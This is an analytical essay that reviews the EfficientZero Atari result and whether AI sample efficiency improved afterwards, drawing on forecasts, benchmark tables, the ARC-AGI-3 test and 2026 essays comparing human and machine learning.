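Matthew Barnett, a commenter on Gwern's post, compared the result with a forecast from 2016. The forecast came from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey of 352 machine learning researchers that asked random groups of them when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. One milestone, "Atari fifty", was to outperform human novices on half of Atari games after only 20 minutes of play and with no game-specific knowledge. The combined forecast of the 33 people who answered gave it a 50% chance within 6.6 years, or by about the end of 2022.

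That figure averages the different answers respondents gave to two versions of the question. According to Barnett, one version yielded a 50% chance within five years, and so by 2021, while the other yielded a 25% chance that it would take at least 20 years. Respondents were asked when each milestone would be feasible, which Grace (2020) explains in *Atari early* means that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

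Gwern thought that EfficientZero might already have met the milestone, or come close. After two hours, it had about 1.9 times the tester's score. If its score had risen linearly, it would have had about 0.3 times the tester's score after twenty minutes, which seemed plausible for a novice. The survey did not define how well a novice plays.

The estimate has several weaknesses. It uses the mean, but the milestone concerns half the games, and the median gives only about 0.2 times the tester's score. Also, if "Atari games" means the usual set of 57, a program could beat novices on all 26 games in the benchmark and still fall short of half.

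The straight line is doubtful here too. Gwern based it on charts whose horizontal axis shows 220,000 training updates, which he mistook for frames. In separate tests, Ye and colleagues trained agents for only 100,000 updates. These agents scored 389 in Breakout, compared with 407 after the full training, but 6,219 in Asterix, compared with 16,844. Progress therefore differed between the games. Only a comparison with actual novices after 20 minutes of play could have settled the matter.

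The people running later surveys did not treat Atari fifty as settled. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists two of the 2016 milestones as achieved: beating top players at poker, and beating the human benchmark on all the Atari games, which DeepMind's Agent57 did in 2020 with no limit on practice. Atari fifty is not on that list, and it appears again among the milestones in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a 2023 survey.

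### The comparison with human learning

A LessWrong commenter raised another objection, accepting the scores but questioning what they had to do with people. The commenter imagined someone who plays a chess program for 15 minutes, just long enough to learn the rules, and then spends 8,000 years playing chess in their head. That person would be good at chess after 15 minutes of play, but only if the 8,000 years of practice weren't counted.

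The settings that Ye and colleagues list show roughly how much EfficientZero practises in this way. Each training update draws 256 samples of stored play, each covering five steps, and almost every step requires a new search with 50 simulations. Over 220,000 updates, that comes to about 14 billion predicted steps, or about 30 years of play at the games' normal speed, compared with two hours of real play. However, these steps are short look-aheads from positions the program has actually reached, not complete games.

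Gwern replied that the program alternates between imagined and real play, so it can keep correcting its model. A chess player who had never seen an *en passant* capture in those first 15 minutes could not discover the move by thinking, but would learn it when it came up in a later game. He did not accept that the extra practice made the result less important, and wrote that if people can't learn efficiently from imagined games, "so much the worse for them".

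The first commenter answered that the amount of practice was a clue to how the system works and how it differs from a brain, and that the comparison was not meant as a race. Someone else pointed out that people may also rehearse without noticing, as when they dream about Tetris after playing it, so nobody knows how many games a person plays in their head. Others mentioned that human players have prior experience and that people design games for other people.

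Both sides were partly right, because they were addressing different questions. Sample efficiency counts only real experience, so the imagined play does not undermine the claim that deep RL can learn from two hours of data. In robotics, where real experience is slow and expensive to collect, replacing it with computation is worthwhile, as the first commenter accepted. But the result is weak evidence about how people learn, because the program reached a score similar to theirs with far less prior knowledge and a great deal of explicit search.

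It also gives little support to Gwern's aside that the brain has 5 to 10 extra orders of magnitude of computing power. Commenters in the same discussion estimated that EfficientZero's four GPUs and the human brain each perform between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. On those estimates, the program had about as much computing power as the person it was compared with, and used it for many more hours.

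## Did the expected progress follow?

1a3orn made the clearest forecast, at the end of the November 2021 essay on how EfficientZero works. 1a3orn expected sample efficiency to improve within 6 to 24 months, by at least 25% near the start of that period and at least 100% near the end, "in private if not in public". After that, 1a3orn expected gains on Atari to shrink and researchers to turn to larger games and to agents that handle many tasks.

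The first part rested on how easy the gains had looked. One paper had made three useful changes to a leading program, none of them a large departure, and training was cheap. 1a3orn thought the field mainly lacked engineers who could run the experiments quickly, and possibly also lacked interest. 1a3orn suggested replacing the consistency loss with a contrastive one as a next step, but withdrew the suggestion after Ankesh Anand commented that his team had seen no benefit from the swap on Atari when developing SPR.

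EfficientZero needed about 500 times less data than DQN had six years earlier. There was also little room for another gain that large, because it would mean matching people after about 13 seconds of play, which is hardly long enough to learn the rules.

In early 2023, 1a3orn graded these forecasts and judged the first wrong so far, because EfficientZero still held the record and the early 25% gain had not happened. 1a3orn judged that the shift to broader tasks had happened, but said that good evidence for it would require a full literature review. A third conclusion, that RL could improve a lot without major new ideas, still seemed right but was a matter of judgement.

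### The record on Atari 100k

1a3orn graded the forecast when its window still had most of a year left. In 2023, Schwarzer and colleagues published BBF ("bigger, better, faster"), a model-free agent that builds on SPR. BBF uses a much larger network than SPR and trains it many more times on each step of play. EfficientZero V2 came out in 2024, after the window had closed.

| Agent | Year | Searches before each move | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
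|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (revised scores) | 2021 | Yes | 194% | 109% | about 105% |
| DreamerV3 (re-implementation) | 2023 | No | 115% | 58% | 52% |
| BBF | 2023 | No | 225% | 92% | 105% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Yes | 243% | 129% | not reported here |
| Simulus | 2025 | No | 161% | 74% | 91% |
| EASimulus | 2026 | No | 182% | 77% | 100% |

*From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the DreamerV3, Simulus and EASimulus figures. All three agents learn a model of the game and train inside it, but they choose each real move without a search. EASimulus is a version of Simulus that is also trained to predict which parts of the screen are about to change.

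BBF's mean was 16% above EfficientZero's, but its median was lower. V2's mean was 25% higher and its median 18% higher. These are gains in score, though, and the forecast was about sample efficiency. The rough curve for MuZero Reanalyze, on which the score grows as the amount of play to the power 0.58, gives a way to convert one into the other:

$$1.16^{1/0.58} \approx 1.3, \qquad 1.25^{1/0.58} \approx 1.5$$

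On that conversion, BBF was about 30% more sample-efficient than EfficientZero, and V2 was about 50% more. The 25% gain therefore arguably arrived within the window, though later than 1a3orn expected and only on the mean score. No public result reached the 100% gain, even counting V2. We don't know what the laboratories achieved in private. These numbers are rough estimates because the exponent comes from a different program. A proper test would count how many steps each agent needs to reach EfficientZero's score.

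The current record holder is harder to identify than it should be. Peng and colleagues call EASimulus's mean a new record and its interquartile mean the first superhuman one for a model-based agent. Both claims hold only if agents that search are excluded. EfficientZero had a higher mean in 2021, and its interquartile mean was already around 105%. Peng and colleagues state the exclusion, which they consider fairer because search adds computation, and note that search could be added to their own agent.

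*JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also compares its agent with others that don't search, and it too omits BBF from its baselines. Its figures suggest that leaving out search doesn't guarantee fast training. A training run on an A100 takes 7 hours for STORM, 38 for JEDI, 98 for DIAMOND and 168 for IRIS. EfficientZero's revised settings imply about 34 GPU-hours, although its developers did not name the GPU.

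No agent in the table has passed V2 on the mean or the median. This doesn't prove that V2 still holds the record, because papers that leave out search might not include its successor.

Agents have also improved little on the hardest games, which the averages don't show. The human reference score is still higher than every agent's in the V2 and EASimulus comparisons on eight of the 26 games: Alien, Amidar, Battle Zone, Frostbite, Hero, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye and Seaquest. EASimulus scores 580 on Frostbite, about 12% of the human level, which is twice EfficientZero's score but far below the 1,821 that SPR reached in 2020. Lim and colleagues propose reporting a harmonic mean as well, because it is sensitive to progress on games where agents do badly, while a few more points in Breakout barely change it.

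### Planning, exploration and robots

Vanessa Kosoy commented under Gwern's post that model-based RL seemed to be "pulling way ahead" of model-free RL. That did not happen on Atari 100k. BBF, which does no planning, overtook EfficientZero's mean score within two years, and it still beats EASimulus on all three averages. EfficientZero V2, which is model-based, then retook the lead. Both kinds of agent kept using self-prediction, which BBF inherited from SPR. Outside games, the RL that developers use to improve language models at mathematics and programming is also mostly model-free. It reinforces successful attempts and does not learn a separate model to plan with.

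Gwern expected that Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall would not be "incredibly hard to solve". He proposed making several predictions of what would happen next and sending the agent where they differed, since differing predictions indicate parts of a game the agent hasn't yet learned.

Whether this expectation was met depends on what counts as solving the games. If Gwern meant that they were solvable at all, he was right when he wrote it. Agent57 had already beaten the human benchmark on both, helped by rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. Go-Explore, which Gwern mentioned, had solved Montezuma's Revenge with the help of a hand-written rule for deciding which situations were new.

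Atari 100k doesn't test whether agents can solve these two games with human amounts of practice, because it leaves both out. The closest game it includes is Private Eye, a detective game in which rewards are also rare. Five years of work on the benchmark have barely improved scores on it. EfficientZero scored 97 points, V2 and EASimulus each score about 100, and the human reference is 69,571.

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano wrote that he would be really surprised if the EfficientZero paper turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making deep RL work for robots. Much larger and better-funded teams were already working on that problem, and he did not expect a small Atari project to overtake them.

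Christiano's bet looks good given what has happened since. Gwern observed in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that robotics had benefited greatly from models pretrained on other kinds of data, including language models. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes developers collecting millions of hours of demonstrations for robots to learn from. Both approaches rely on large amounts of prior data, whereas EfficientZero learned from scratch with two hours of experience. EfficientZero may still have had some influence, and V2 did extend the method to simulated robot control.

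### From one game to many

Christiano also thought that learning 57 Atari games jointly was a more interesting problem than learning one of them absurdly quickly. EfficientZero trains a new network for each game, and so do most of its successors. When researchers report results on several benchmarks, they have usually trained the same algorithm from scratch on each task, with the same settings.

That matters for 1a3orn's second forecast. The evidence for a shift included DreamerV3, which did well on Atari 100k and several other benchmarks and learned to find a diamond in the building game Minecraft. Running a method on many benchmarks tests whether it is robust, not whether an agent can use what it learned in one game to learn another faster. Peng and colleagues tested their method on 55 tasks and still list building a single model that shares knowledge across tasks as an unsolved problem.

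The other example was Gato, which DeepMind introduced in 2022. Gato is a single network that plays Atari games, controls a robot arm and holds conversations, but it learned mainly by imitating recordings of other agents and people. 1a3orn thought in 2023 that its ultimate impact was unclear. In his later essay, Gwern was harsher, citing Gato as an example of robotics training that had shown "*zero* transfer to other tasks".

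Researchers have also moved to more demanding single games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) reports most of its results on Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, and puts Atari 100k in an appendix. Crafter has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to making iron tools. The score is a geometric mean of their success rates, so an agent can't make up for failing at some achievements by repeating the easy ones.

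The agent, EMERALD, scored 58.1%, compared with 50.5% for human experts. It made an iron pickaxe in 41.5% of games, compared with 26% for the experts, but found a diamond in only 0.5%, compared with their 12%. It had 10 million steps of experience, 100 times the Atari 100k allowance. EMERALD therefore extends what these agents can learn, but its results don't extend the claim that they learn as fast as people.

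Dreamer 4 (2025) reduced the need for new experience in a different way. It learned a model of Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, practised inside that model, and then found diamonds without having played the real game during training. Its sample efficiency is perfect if only new experience counts, but the recordings contain more hours of Minecraft than most players will ever see.

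### Learning unfamiliar games

The fastest progress in learning new games has come from language models, which start with an enormous amount of prior knowledge. The best test for showing this is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error.

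The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a system takes to complete a game's levels, compared with people who are also new to the game. A system that wins after thousands of random moves scores low. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures learning speed more directly than Atari 100k, which gives every agent the same amount of practice and then measures skill.

The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that at launch, people could solve all the games and the leading AI models scored under 1%. Newer models have done far better.

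This is close to what one would expect if Gwern's 2021 argument was right. If deep RL could match people without prior knowledge, systems with such knowledge should learn new games much faster. But the result differs from EfficientZero's because EfficientZero started from nothing, while language models depend on pretraining. They can also learn one of these games without changing their networks, by reasoning about what they have seen so far.

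The rise in scores probably came from both a greater ability to learn and more targeted practice, since developers could train their models on similar puzzles once the test was public. The two effects can't be separated using the scores alone.

### The 2026 dispute over sample efficiency

Two essays published a week apart in June 2026 also addressed whether AI has become better at learning or has just been trained on more data. The first, on LessWrong, argued that most of the apparent gap between people and deep learning comes from unfair comparisons. In this view, a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours is completing a very long training run, after nearly two decades of learning how objects, roads and other people behave.

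The essay's best evidence is an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who took a simple platform game and removed visual cues that people rely on, so that ladders no longer looked like ladders and enemies no longer looked dangerous. When the main object cues were all hidden, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Most of these changes had little effect on an RL agent playing a smaller version of the game, because it had no prior knowledge of objects like ladders. People's speed in a new game evidently depends a lot on what they already know.

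Patel took the opposite side in the second essay. He doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks developers have mainly broadened and improved the data. He estimates that a person hears and reads perhaps 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). He calls the gap close to a millionfold, though the lower end of his range gives about 50,000-fold.

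He answers the objection that evolution did the pretraining by arguing that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to store anything like the contents of a trained network. He also argues that prior knowledge can't explain why new skills remain so expensive to teach a model. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but even after pretraining a model, developers hire large numbers of experts to write examples for each skill they want it to have.

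A third reply concerns size. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, many more than current models have parameters, and larger models learn more from each example. Patel's answer uses an equation from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of language models, which predicts a model's error $L$ from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.34,\quad \beta \approx 0.28$$

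$E$ is the error that no model can avoid. When developers divide a fixed computing budget in the best way between size and data, the size term is $\beta/\alpha \approx 0.82$ times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total error. The data needed would fall by

$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Patel rounds this to ten. Either figure is tiny next to a gap of 50,000 or more, so bigger models trained in the current way would not close the gap. But the equation describes models learning text from scratch. It doesn't cover how quickly a trained model picks up an unfamiliar task, and the LessWrong essay claims that models are already close to people at that.

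The two essays partly measure different things. A model can grasp a new notation from one example in its instructions, even though training may still need thousands of attempts to make a skill permanent. Patel's point about new skills is harder to answer because it compares a pretrained person with a pretrained model. A critic made a similar point under the LessWrong essay, saying that no existing general algorithm could spend 18 years' worth of time in virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author gave a probability of about 60% to a weaker claim, that a much larger system related to EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving.

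Gwern's later position falls between the two. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he treats it as an unsolved puzzle that neural networks need vastly more data than people for general training, yet seem to learn about as efficiently in narrow, like-for-like comparisons. He rejects one of the LessWrong essay's explanations, that people take in huge amounts of data through their senses, because most of that data is repetitive and blind and deaf people are not much less intelligent than others. Patel makes the same argument.

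Gwern proposes that brains are far larger than their data would seem to require, and that they learn in unusually big steps from a small but varied set of experiences. Such a learner would memorise little and perform badly for a long time before settling on an understanding that generalises well. He suggests testing this by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps at high learning rates. Patel's calculation doesn't rule this out, since it is based on the usual way of training. But Gwern himself rates the idea "unlikely".

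In the essay, Gwern changes the emphasis of his 2021 aside about the brain's supposed extra computing power. He now suggests that the brain's extra size may explain how people learn so much from so little.
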